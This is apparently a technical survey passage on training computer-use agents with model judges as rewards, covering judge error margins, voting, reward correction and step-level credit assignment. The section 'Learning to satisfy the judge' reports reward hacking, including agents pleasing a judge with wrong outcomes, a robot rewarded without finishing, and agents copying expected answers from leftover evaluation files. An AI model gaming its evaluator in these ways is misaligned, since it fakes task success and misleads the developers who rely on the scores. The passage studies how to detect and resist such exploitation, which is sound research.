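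Finally, the environment has to stay available until the judge has finished. Developers can keep a virtual machine running or restore a snapshot, which takes about 15 seconds on AndroidWorld, but they can't take a snapshot of someone else's website. Replaying the attempt is not always an option either. *ProRe* can repeat the policy's actions on several emulators to run probes in parallel, but repeating the lamp purchase on a live shop would place a new order each time. If an old recording's environment no longer exists, the judge has to rely on the recording alone.

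## How a judge's errors change what the agent learns

A wrong verdict during training makes the agent more likely to repeat a failed attempt or abandon a successful one, whereas on a benchmark it only lowers the judge's score. Li and colleagues calculated the size of the training effect for a simplified case.

### The margin scales the training signal

Suppose the policy can make only two attempts at a task: a good one, with probability p, and a bad one, with probability 1 − p. The judge passes the good attempt with probability r (its recall) and the bad one with probability a (its false-positive rate). The expected reward is

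p × r + (1 − p) × a = a + (r − a) × p

GRPO and related methods adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward, which is the gradient. Training changes p but not r or a, so

gradient of expected reward = (r − a) × gradient of p

The margin r − a is the rate at which the judge passes good attempts minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. A perfect judge has a margin of 1. With a margin of 0.5, the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect judge but is half as large. At zero, the judge passes good and bad attempts equally often, so the agent learns nothing. Below zero, the judge passes bad attempts more often than good ones, so the agent learns to fail.

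The table applies this to Li and colleagues' benchmark, OGRBench, with Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge. The false-positive rates, margins and last column are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| What the judge checks | Recall | False-positive rate | Margin | Precision on OGRBench | Precision if 10% of attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen at a time | 69% | 34% | 0.35 | 67% | 18% |
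| Last two screens | 71% | 12% | 0.59 | 86% | 40% |
| Milestones (*OS-Themis*) | 82% | 6% | 0.76 | 93% | 59% |

The average update with *OS-Themis* is about 2.2 times as large as with the judge that checks one screen at a time. But *OS-Themis* would still make many mistakes when judging a weak policy. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeeded, it would pass 82 of the successes and 57 of the failures.

By this calculation, the judge's errors slow learning without changing its direction, but only if the judge is equally likely to pass every kind of failed attempt.

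### Precision can rise while the margin falls

Li and colleagues advise developers to give up some recall for higher precision once recall is high enough. Suppose a judge has recall r and false-positive rate a, and making it stricter lowers recall by δ and the false-positive rate by Δ. Precision rises if r × Δ > a × δ, but the margin between recall and the false-positive rate grows only if Δ > δ. For example, if a judge with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate loses 8 points of recall, its false-positive rate has to fall by more than 2 points to improve precision and by more than 8 to improve the margin.

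In *CUARewardBench*, the judging setup with higher precision had the smaller margin. GLM-4.5V alone, with the stricter of the two prompts, had 82.9% precision and a margin of 60 points. When Qwen2.5-VL-32B also had to judge the attempt successful, precision rose to 90.1% but the margin fell to 52 points.

GRPO changes this comparison because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If q is the share of attempts that the judge passes, the average advantage of a true success exceeds that of a true failure by

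(r − a) / √(q × (1 − q))

in a large group. A strict judge passes fewer attempts, so when successes are rare, the denominator is smaller and makes up for some of the lost recall. The last two columns below give this difference for two success rates, assuming that every task is equally hard.

| When an attempt passes | Precision on the benchmark | Margin | Signal at 10% success | Signal at 50% success |
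|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V passes it | 82.9% | 60 points | 1.45 | 1.21 |
| GLM-4.5V and Qwen2.5-VL-32B both pass it | 90.1% | 52 points | 1.61 | 1.11 |
| At least two of three judges pass it | 81.6% | 66 points | 1.49 | 1.32 |

The third judge is GLM-4.5V with the *ZeroGUI* prompt. The strictest rule has the smallest margin, but it gives the strongest signal when 10% of attempts succeed and the weakest when half do. Li and colleagues' advice therefore suits a policy that rarely succeeds better than one that already solves most of its tasks.

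### Majority and unanimous voting

A developer can ask the judge several times and combine the answers. Under majority voting, an attempt passes if more than half the answers are yes. Under unanimous voting, every answer has to be yes. A third rule passes the attempt if any answer is yes. For three independent votes from a judge with 80% recall and a 20% false-positive rate, the results would be:

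| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Majority of three | 90% | 10% | 79 points |
| All three | 51% | 1% | 50 points |
| Any of three | 99% | 49% | 50 points |

Li and colleagues saw the same trade-offs when they tested these rules with *OS-Themis*. As they added votes under the unanimous rule, precision rose and then levelled off, while recall kept falling. Majority voting kept accuracy fairly stable, but recall dipped whenever the number of votes was even, since a tie counts as a rejection.

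However, repeated answers from one model are far from independent. Yang and colleagues required four yes votes from the *ZeroGUI* judge. If the votes had been independent, only about seven of its 29 correct passes would have remained, but 24 did, along with 15 of its 25 false passes. Voting mainly removes cases where the judge's answer varies between runs, so it leaves most of the judge's consistent mistakes in place.

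### Why voting may have helped *ZeroGUI*

The test set had 47 successful attempts. Losing ten false passes and five correct ones widened the judge's margin only if the ten were a larger share of the failed attempts than the five were of the successful ones. That requires fewer than 94 failed attempts, so more than a third of all attempts must have succeeded. The actual share is unknown. The untrained agent solved only 17.7% of OSWorld tasks, but the generated tasks may have been easier. The agent trained with voting still scored 1.6 points higher than the one trained without it.

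GRPO's normalisation is one possible reason. If 20% of attempts succeeded, voting would lower the margin from 48 to 43 points, but the normalised signal would stay at about 1.15. With normalisation, voting breaks even at a success rate of about 18% instead of 33%.

Yang and colleagues also discarded every task on which all 64 attempts received the same verdict, and kept collecting attempts until they had enough data for an update. With a stricter judge, they therefore had to collect more attempts, but the training batch did not get smaller.

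A third possibility is that false passes do more harm than missed successes. If the policy fails every attempt at a task, a perfect judge gives each attempt the same reward, so the task gives GRPO no learning signal. If the judge wrongly passes one of those attempts, GRPO reinforces only that failed attempt. In a group of 64 attempts, it gets an advantage of about +7.9, and each of the others gets −0.13.

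Li and colleagues used groups of four. At the false-positive rates on OGRBench, the judge that checks one screen at a time would give mixed verdicts in about 80% of groups of this size that contain only failures. The two-screen judge would do so in about 40% and *OS-Themis* in about 23%. The effects of these false passes would cancel out over many groups if they were spread randomly across kinds of failure, but if the judge keeps passing the same kind, training makes that failure more common.

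A missed success causes the opposite problem on tasks that the policy always solves, but a weak policy has few of those. Yang and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that a rewarded attempt guides the policy much more than a rejected one because it gives the policy a specific behaviour to copy.

Tencent trained its agent *UI-Mate* (2026) with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Tencent omitted the division to avoid unstable updates when almost all attempts have the same outcome. For attempts of equal length, this would lower the advantage of a lone false pass in a group of 64 from 7.9 to about 1. *UI-Mate*'s rewards come from generated scripts, which can also be wrong. In a language model's audit of scripts that had passed an automatic filter, about 18% didn't match the instruction.

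The gain of 1.6 points could also be chance, since it comes from a single score for each version of the judge.

### Giving no verdict when judges disagree

*CUARewardBench* proposes the Unanimous Prompt Ensemble, which uses the three judges in the last row of that benchmark's table. An attempt passes if all three answer yes, fails if all three answer no, and otherwise gets no verdict. Ordinary unanimous voting would fail any attempt on which the judges disagreed.

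The ensemble has a precision of 89.8% and a negative predictive value of 93.3%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Actual outcome | Passed | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 successes | 79 | 6 | 54 |
| 133 failures | 9 | 84 | 40 |

The margin is 83 points among the attempts that get a verdict, but the ensemble gives no verdict on 94 of the 272 attempts (35%). A developer would therefore need about three attempts for every two verdicts. Only about 18% of groups of four attempts would have a verdict on every attempt if abstentions were independent. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the ensemble's precision drops to about 48%.

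*CUARewardBench* doesn't test the ensemble in reinforcement learning, and it says the missing verdicts may be concentrated among attempts that would be especially useful for training. For example, the judges might disagree more often about an unusual but correct solution than about a routine one.

### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, keep every verdict and adjust the reward instead. They first estimate the judge's recall r and false-positive rate a on labelled attempts. Then they replace the verdict, 0 or 1, with

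corrected reward = (verdict − a) / (r − a)

The denominator is the margin. If r is 0.8 and a is 0.1, the reward is +1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a rejection. The average reward is then 1 for successful attempts (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14) and 0 for failed ones (0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14), as with a perfect judge.

Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, sees only the instruction and the last screenshot. They trained the agent UI-TARS with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a method that uses a second network to estimate expected rewards. They trained one model for each of three operating systems and a single model for all three. The table gives success rates.

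| Training | macOSWorld | WindowsAgentArena | OSWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One model, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One model, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate models, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate models, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction raised the score in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.1 points for the separate models and 1.6 points for the single model. Better information about which attempts succeeded is an unlikely explanation, because the formula only shifts and rescales the verdicts without changing which attempts pass.

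With GRPO, the correction would have no effect if the error rates were the same for the whole group, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the change of scale. With PPO, the correction can affect the size of the updates. On Linux, the judge's published results imply a recall of 48% and a false-positive rate of 25%, so the correction makes the difference between the rewards for a pass and a rejection more than four times as large. It also turns a rejection into a penalty, which is smaller for longer attempts because the method discounts later rewards. A different learning rate might have produced some of the same gains.

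The results also fit the theory poorly. Each operating system has its own error rates, so in the single model the correction can change how much each system influences training. The separate models don't have this advantage, yet they gained more. Sumyk and Kosovan report only one score per setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

The method also needs labelled data. Sumyk and Kosovan set aside a third of their 7,560 tasks to estimate the error rates. They acknowledge that these rates may change as the agent improves. If the false-positive rate in the example rose from 10% to 40% during training and the developer kept using the old estimate, failed attempts would receive an average reward of 0.43 instead of 0.

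### Training agents with *OS-Themis*

Li and colleagues trained two agents on 96 generated tasks, with four attempts per task, and tested them on AndroidWorld, whose scripts measured success independently of the judge. The margins below are calculated from the Android part of OGRBench.

| Source of the reward | Margin on Android | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45.3% | 47.6% |
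| World State Model | 15 points | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| Last two screens, Qwen3-VL-235B | 64 points | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| *OS-Themis*, Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 points | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| *OS-Themis*, Qwen3-VL-235B | about 84 points | 51.3% | 54.7% |

The 8B agent's score always rises with the judge's margin. The 4B agent, however, learned more from the World State Model than from the two-screen judge, whose margin is over four times as large.

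Differences of this size could easily be noise. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks, so each task counts for almost 0.9 points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs. *OS-Themis* did better than both rivals with both agents and both judge sizes. That consistency makes a real advantage more likely, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

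In a larger experiment, the 4B agent's score rose 10.3 points to 55.6% after training on 1,024 tasks. Li and colleagues didn't train an agent with another judge at this scale, so the result shows that *OS-Themis* can support longer training, but not that it works better than a simpler judge.

*OS-Themis* also uses its judge to filter 15,110 recorded attempts and trains agents to imitate those that pass. This improved the 4B agent by 6.9 points and the 8B agent by 5.0, more than filtering with either the two-screen judge or the one that checks one screen at a time. Imitating all the attempts made both agents worse. Precision matters more directly here than in GRPO, because the agent is trained to copy every failed attempt that the judge passes, while rejecting a successful attempt only reduces the amount of data.

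Wan and colleagues later compared four reward sources on three groups of OSWorld tasks, which covered Chrome, the presentation program Impress and operating-system settings. Each group had 12 to 24 training and test tasks. Each score is the average of tests run at regular intervals during training, so an agent that learns slowly scores lower even if it eventually catches up.

| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
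|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| *OS-Themis* | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| *SeekJudge* | 28.0% | 31.6% |

Averaged over both agents, *OS-Themis* was about 2.5 points below the scripts and roughly level with CUAJudge, which judges from many screenshots in one prompt. Wan and colleagues estimated a standard error of 1.15 points for such averages by repeating some runs. The advantage that *OS-Themis*'s milestone method had on AndroidWorld therefore did not appear in this test.

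Low recall may be part of the reason. During training on Chrome tasks, UI-TARS-1.5-7B solved an average of 12.6% of them with *OS-Themis*, compared with 34.2% with CUAJudge and 41.3% with the scripts. Li and colleagues warn that too little recall makes rewards sparse and slows learning.

Agents trained with *SeekJudge* scored 3.3 points higher than agents trained with the scripts. Its reward is a continuous score that includes ratings of individual steps, so it can rank attempts that a script would all fail. But a pass-or-fail version also beat the scripts on Impress, 35.9% to 30.4%. Agents trained with the scripts had the highest success rate on the training tasks but not on the test tasks, so they may have learned solutions that worked only on the training tasks.

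### Learning to satisfy the judge

A judge can have a large margin on a benchmark and still train the agent to fail. Suppose that at the start of training, 10% of attempts to buy a lamp send it to the right address, 10% send it to the wrong one, and 80% never reach the payment page. The judge rejects all the unfinished attempts, but passes 80% of the correct purchases and 90% of those sent to the wrong address, perhaps because it treats the extra steps of checking the address as mistakes.

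This judge passes only 9 of every 90 failures, a false-positive rate of 10%, and its margin is 70 points. But sending the purchase to the wrong address earns the highest expected reward. If training led the agent to do this every time, the judge's pass rate would rise from 17% to 90% while true success fell to zero. The false-positive rate would also reach 90%, so neither the original margin nor a correction based on it would reveal the problem.

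Li and colleagues warn that agents could exploit gaps in their judge's reasoning in this way. The clearest example among web agents is the reward hacking in *OpenWebRL*. The robotics paper *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut, using a vision-language model's judgments as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model often gave a reward before the robot had finished, and training reinforced the actions that led to those false positives.

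Wan and colleagues checked for the same problem by comparing each judge's pass rate during training with that of the scripts. CUAJudge's pass rate was 25.0 points higher than the scripts', compared with 4.2 points for *SeekJudge* and 2.9 for *OS-Themis*. CUAJudge therefore passed at least a quarter of the attempts that the scripts failed, though some of these may have been valid solutions. A gap that widened during training would be stronger evidence that the agent was learning to exploit the judge.

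*ZeroGUI* may show a milder effect. OSWorld includes 30 impossible tasks, which the agent should report as impossible. Judging by the published averages, UI-TARS did so for about 90% of them before training and about 70% afterwards, even though its success rate on feasible tasks rose. Yang and colleagues suggest that false passes made the agent overconfident, or that the judge lacked the knowledge of the software needed to recognise impossible tasks. Their training data already included some impossible tasks, and in a test on three programs, leaving these out lowered the success rate on such tasks from 41.3% to 22.1%.

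An agent can also learn to satisfy a judge without any change to its model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that automatically optimized an agent's prompt. The new prompt imitated the judge's preferred wording, and the score rose although the agent was no better at identifying defects. In other runs, agents found the expected answers in files left over from earlier evaluations. The researchers noticed because these agents passed a test case that no agent could pass without cheating. Developers could include such cases in training and treat any passing verdict on one as a warning.

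Not every project has found exploitation. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent trained on web tasks with model judges, including GPT-4o. The developers inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial signs of reward hacking. They also built a set of 300 human-labelled attempts to measure how often their judge was wrong. The AndroidWorld results for *OS-Themis* are also reassuring, because the agents improved when scored by the scripts, which they never trained against.

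These checks work only if they are independent of the judge. During training, Li and colleagues scored some validation tasks with scripts and others with the same judge that supplied the reward. An agent that had learned to fool the judge would also do well on the latter. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, measures the gap between the reward and a trusted score, and how often failures start to receive a reward. Developers could track both for computer-use agents by having people label a small sample of attempts throughout training.

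### Making a judge harder to exploit

One option is to retrain the judge as the agent changes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) cites *WebRL*, whose developers trained the judge on the policy's own attempts so that the training data would include the kinds of mistakes the policy currently makes. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable during prolonged training is still an open problem. Sun and colleagues take a related approach with OS-Shepherd, a family of judges they developed alongside *OSReward*. The most common error in their tests was accepting unfinished tasks, so they used reinforcement learning to train the judges specifically against it.

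In *GSAR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the judge a reference for each task, the last screenshot of a successful attempt. A model marks the elements that show the task is complete. For some tasks that no model can solve, a person produces the reference. During training, the judge compares the reference with the agent's current screen and reads the list of actions. The method was over 90% accurate on more than 300 AndroidWorld attempts.

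A reference makes it harder for the agent to pass with a screen that only looks plausible, but it helps only with details that the screen shows. If the reference for the lamp purchase were a page with the text "Thank you for your order", an order sent to the wrong address would still match it. Valid solutions that end on a different screen might also fail.

The survey also describes SmartSnap, in which the agent has to collect screenshots that prove it completed the task. The judge then has less to read, and an agent that opened the order details would provide the missing address. However, the agent also chooses what the judge sees, so it could learn to leave out screens that show its mistakes.

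## Assigning credit to single steps

Even a correct verdict doesn't show which step decided the outcome. Suppose three of four attempts to buy the lamp succeed and the judge correctly rejects the fourth. GRPO applies one advantage to the whole attempt, so all 40 steps receive −1.73. Finding the lamp and entering the discount code are therefore penalized as much as changing the delivery option at step 31.

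Comparing attempts corrects part of this. If the three successful attempts also entered the code, each contributes +0.58 to that action, and the four contributions roughly cancel. Choosing faster delivery keeps its penalty because only the failed attempt did it, but so does every other action unique to that attempt, such as sorting the lamps by price. Training can separate the harmful choice from the harmless one only after more attempts in which one occurs without the other.

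Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on this credit assignment problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than for a single answer. The estimate uses the variance of the update, which grows with the number of actions. Measured as a standard deviation, the noise would be about ten times as large.

Longer attempts also contribute more in total because they have more steps. *UI-Mate* corrects for this by weighting each attempt's reward by its number of turns when computing the average. For a successful attempt of 20 turns with reward 1 and a failed attempt of 40 turns with reward 0, the weighting lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.33. The successful attempt's total contribution changes from +10 to +13.3, and the failed attempt's changes from −20 to −13.3. Every step of the failed attempt still gets the same penalty.

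### What a step contributed

Zhang defines an action's credit as the average reward after the agent takes that action minus the average reward after it takes an alternative from the same starting state. In the lamp example, a developer could restore the shop to its state before step 31 and let the agent continue ten times with each delivery option. If nine attempts succeed with standard delivery and two with faster delivery, choosing faster delivery has a credit of 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.

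Running four continuations after every step of a 40-step attempt would take about 3,100 extra steps, and the developer can't restore the earlier state on a live website. Researchers therefore mostly use step scores that need less computation. *AgentRM* (2025) compares three kinds on nine agent tasks: explicit step rewards, implicit step rewards and a prompted judge.

An explicit reward comes from a model trained to score steps. In mathematics, the training labels can come from reruns. Math-Shepherd, for example, marks a step as correct if enough continuations from it reach the right answer. An implicit reward comes from comparing a model before and after training on preferred answers. An action's score is the increase in its log-probability. A prompted judge needs no such training, but its scores depend on how well it can read the attempt.

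Zhang regards all such scores as predictions of credit unless someone has checked them against reruns. The record may not show whether a step caused the outcome. For example, if the shop resets the address whenever a session expires, the lamp purchase might have failed with standard delivery too, and no judge could tell this from the screenshots.

The survey sorts methods by the unit that receives credit, from single tokens to whole agents, and by how they calculate that credit, for example with reruns, a learned value estimate or a language model's judgement. *SEAgent* and *UI-Mate* both use a model's judgement to assign credit to turns.

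### Training on a judge's step labels

In *SEAgent*, Sun and colleagues turn the World State Model's output into step labels by three rules:

- If the attempt succeeded without redundant steps, every action is correct.
- If it succeeded but became redundant at some step, only the actions before that step are correct.
- If it failed, the actions before the first error are correct and the error itself is wrong.

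Steps after the first error get no label. In the lamp purchase, if the judge correctly identified step 31 as the first error, training would reinforce steps 1 to 30, discourage step 31 and ignore steps 32 to 40.

Training combines two losses. For each correct step, the policy proposes eight actions from the recorded state. Each proposal earns one point if it has the same type as the recorded action and up to one more for closeness, measured for example by the distance between two clicks or the similarity of two typed texts. GRPO compares the eight proposals with one another, so training doesn't have to spread a reward across a long attempt. For each wrong step, a second loss, weighted at 0.2, pushes the policy away from the action it took.

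The first loss rewards the agent for repeating its earlier actions. If it clicked "Apply" to submit the discount code, pressing Enter instead would earn no point for action type, even if it worked equally well.

The success rate on OSWorld tasks in five applications (VS Code, GIMP, Impress, VLC and Writer) rose from 11.3% to 34.5%. Step labels were not the only contributor. A language model also generated practice tasks of increasing difficulty, and the final agent learned from 3,500 successful attempts by five specialist agents before more reinforcement learning.

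| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Verdicts only, one agent per application | 21.8% |
| Step labels, one agent per application | 32.2% |
| Step labels, one agent for all five | 30.6% |
| One agent imitating the specialists | 27.9% |
| The same agent after further training with step labels | 34.5% |

The second and third rows are the closest comparison. Sun and colleagues adapted the methods of *DigiRL* and *WebRL*, and both reached 21.8% with the same starting model, judge and task generator. The verdicts thus account for a gain of 10.5 points, and the switch to *SEAgent*'s method for another 10.4. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the step labels, because the two older methods also train a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. A version of GRPO that used only the verdict would have been a cleaner baseline.

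The results depended heavily on the quality of the labels. On VS Code, the untrained agent solved 13.0% of the tasks. It solved 11.6% after GRPO training on labels from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and 34.8% after training on labels from the World State Model.

The penalty for wrong steps added less, raising the score from 34.8% to 37.7%. The percentages fit 23 tasks with three runs each, so the gain amounts to two more successes in 69 attempts. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the score to 26.1%. A penalty discourages a wrong step without indicating the right one, which may be why the smaller weight worked better. Sun and colleagues chose the weight on these VS Code tasks, so the 37.7% may be slightly too high.

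The attempts were short, averaging about nine turns. Finding the first error among nine steps is much easier than finding it among 40, so these results don't show that the method works on long trajectories.

### Locating the first error

ExeVRM, the judge that reads an attempt as a video, can also mark the time range in which the first error occurs. Song and colleagues annotated 200 recordings with the correct range and scored each prediction by its overlap:

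score = time covered by both ranges / time from the earlier start to the later end

The video plays at one frame per second, so a second corresponds to a step. If the error in the lamp purchase lies between seconds 30 and 32, possible predictions would score as follows:

| Predicted range | Shared time | Total span | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–32 | 2 s | 2 s | 1.00 |
| 29–33 | 2 s | 4 s | 0.50 |
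| 31–35 | 1 s | 5 s | 0.20 |
| 0–40 | 2 s | 40 s | 0.05 |
| 33–35 | 0 s | 5 s | 0.00 |

A judge can't score well on this measure by marking most of the attempt. The measure also penalizes near misses heavily, since a range that starts one second too late can score zero. ExeVRM had a higher average overlap than every model it was compared with.

Even a score of 0.5 could be useful in training. A penalty limited to seconds 29 to 33 would leave about 35 of the 40 steps unpenalized. Song and colleagues suggest using the ranges to debug agents and collect better data, but don't test the ranges as a training signal.

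The test may also be easier than real use, because most of the benchmark's failures come from mismatched instructions. If the 200 annotated recordings have a similar mix, the "first error" is often the first step that doesn't fit an instruction the recording wasn't made for.

### Why a step label can be less reliable than a verdict

A wrong step may do no lasting harm. Suppose the agent mistypes the discount code at step 20 and corrects it at step 22, and the address then reverts at step 31. A judge that follows *SEAgent*'s rules literally would correctly label the trajectory a failure. But it would penalise the typing mistake, because that was the first error, and leave the step that caused the failure without a label.

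Corrections cause trouble in successful attempts too. If the agent notices the home address and changes it back, the judge may decide that the attempt became redundant at step 31. The correction and the payment then get no label, so the agent isn't trained on the steps that saved the purchase.

How harmful a step is also depends on what the agent can do afterwards. In the example with ten continuations, choosing faster delivery had a credit of −0.7 because the agent rarely noticed the changed address. If it learned to check the address before paying, eight of the ten might succeed, and the credit would be only −0.1. A step's label can become wrong as the agent improves during training, even if the step is the same. A label for whether the lamp reached the office in a finished trajectory stays correct.

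Step labels are also harder to check. A script can check the final state, but usually not whether a given step was sensible. In the *OSWorld-Pro* tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse at judging whether a step made progress than whether it completed a subgoal. People agreed with one another almost equally well on both questions, so ambiguity explains little of the gap. The *OS-Themis* ablation that required every milestone to pass rejected nearly all successful attempts, which is a reason not to treat each failed check as decisive.

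Errors also accumulate, as they do when a judge checks one screen at a time. If each of 40 labels is correct with 95% probability and the errors are independent, only 13% of attempts have no wrong label. However, a wrong step label does less damage than a wrong verdict because it affects one step instead of all of them. Consistent mistakes, such as always marking a page reload as an error, are the main danger.

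Combining step scores can also hide a fatal mistake. If 39 steps of the lamp purchase score 0.9 and step 31 scores 0.1, the average is still 0.88. This is another form of evidence dilution. Zhang describes a method called PURE that uses the lowest future score instead of the sum, so an agent can't make up for an error with many safe steps. Here the lowest score would be 0.1, as it should be. But it would stay at 0.1 even if the agent later restored the address, so this rule is too strict with repaired mistakes.

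### Giving every slice the full reward

*Qwen-CUA* (2026), a computer-use agent from Alibaba's Qwen team and XLANG Lab, does not use step labels. A long attempt with all its screenshots can exceed the training context before the reward arrives, so the developers cut attempts into overlapping views, moving forward ten turns at a time. In each view, a short placeholder replaces the older screenshots, while the agent's earlier reasoning and actions remain as text.

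The developers give every slice the full reward of its attempt, without dividing or discounting it, because the reward describes the final state and not any single action. For the failed lamp purchase, the slice with the successful search would get the same penalty as the slice with the reverted address. The paper acknowledges that slicing doesn't create step-level credit. Slicing lets the model train on late steps as well as early ones, but it takes many attempts to show which steps matter.

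That can work with enough attempts. *Qwen-CUA* used 16 attempts per task, 128 tasks per update and 1,000 updates, or up to about two million attempts, while *SEAgent*'s VS Code specialist had fewer than 900. The score on a set of held-out tasks rose from 0.734 before reinforcement learning to a peak of 0.770, and the finished agent reached 86.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. Most of that ability came from earlier training, and the developers didn't test step labels at the same scale. Still, the result is evidence that a shared reward can train agents on long tasks. Zhang cites earlier experiments in which agents trained this way learned poorly or fell into repetitive behaviour.

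The rewards came from scripts, which makes the approach safer than it would be with a judge, because a judge's consistent mistakes don't average out over more attempts.

### Faster training without a better final result

*UI-Mate* provides the main evidence against expecting too much from step credit. Its developers at Tencent also used scripts for the outcome and had a teacher model decide how to distribute the resulting signal:

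1. The teacher extracts milestones from successful attempts at the task and merges different valid routes into one structure.
2. It matches each failed attempt to the closest route and marks which milestones the agent completed, tried and failed, or never attempted.
3. It labels turns as progress, error, recovery or redundant, and separates the cause of a failure from its consequences.
4. Training gives more weight to the turns that explain the outcome and skips those without relevant evidence.

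Suppose every step of the failed lamp purchase has an advantage of −0.75, since this version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If step 31 has a raw weight of 5 and the others have 1, the average weight is 1.1. After normalisation, step 31 has a weight of 4.5 and an advantage of about −3.4. The correct steps are left out of the update, so they aren't penalised.

The three approaches treat the purchase very differently:

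| Part of the attempt | One shared verdict | First-error labels | Process credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–30, correct | Penalised | Reinforced | Skipped |
| Step 31, address reverts | Penalised | Penalised | Penalised more strongly |
| Steps 32–40, address not restored | Penalised | Skipped | Penalised where the agent should have corrected the error |

Process credit did not consistently raise final success compared with training on outcomes alone, but agents often reached comparable performance in fewer than half as many updates. *UI-Mate* reports this speedup for process credit combined with a sampling method that favours weak application areas, so how much each contributed is unknown. The number of updates also leaves out the teacher's work in annotating the attempts.

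If step credit mainly reduces noise, one would expect it to speed up learning but not improve the final result. With reliable outcomes and enough attempts, a shared reward is eventually enough to identify the same harmful choices. *SEAgent*'s larger gain may partly reflect its small number of attempts, since faster learning produces a higher score when training is short. Speed may not be the whole explanation, because Sun and colleagues found that the gains levelled off after three rounds. The agents also started from very different levels, and *SEAgent* relied on a judge for its outcomes.

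Process credit might help most when every attempt at a task fails, but *UI-Mate* then has no successful route to compare with. It uses the outcome alone, which gives every attempt an advantage of zero. *SEAgent* can still learn from the steps before each first error, but it may reinforce 30 sensible-looking steps that make no progress on the task.

*UI-Mate* proposes to fill this gap by rewarding milestones and recovery directly, then adding a correction at the last step so that the total equals the script's result. If an attempt to buy the lamp earned 0.75 for three milestones and then failed, the last step would receive −0.75. An agent couldn't raise its total by collecting milestones without finishing the task, but training could still distinguish a failed attempt that got far from one that never found the lamp.

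How much faster learning is worth depends on what each verdict costs. Two million script checks are cheap once the scripts exist. At the *OSWorld-Pro* prices, two million model verdicts would cost about $1.7 million with GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, or roughly $100,000 with the much smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Halving the number of updates would save half the cost of the verdicts, minus the cost of labelling the steps.
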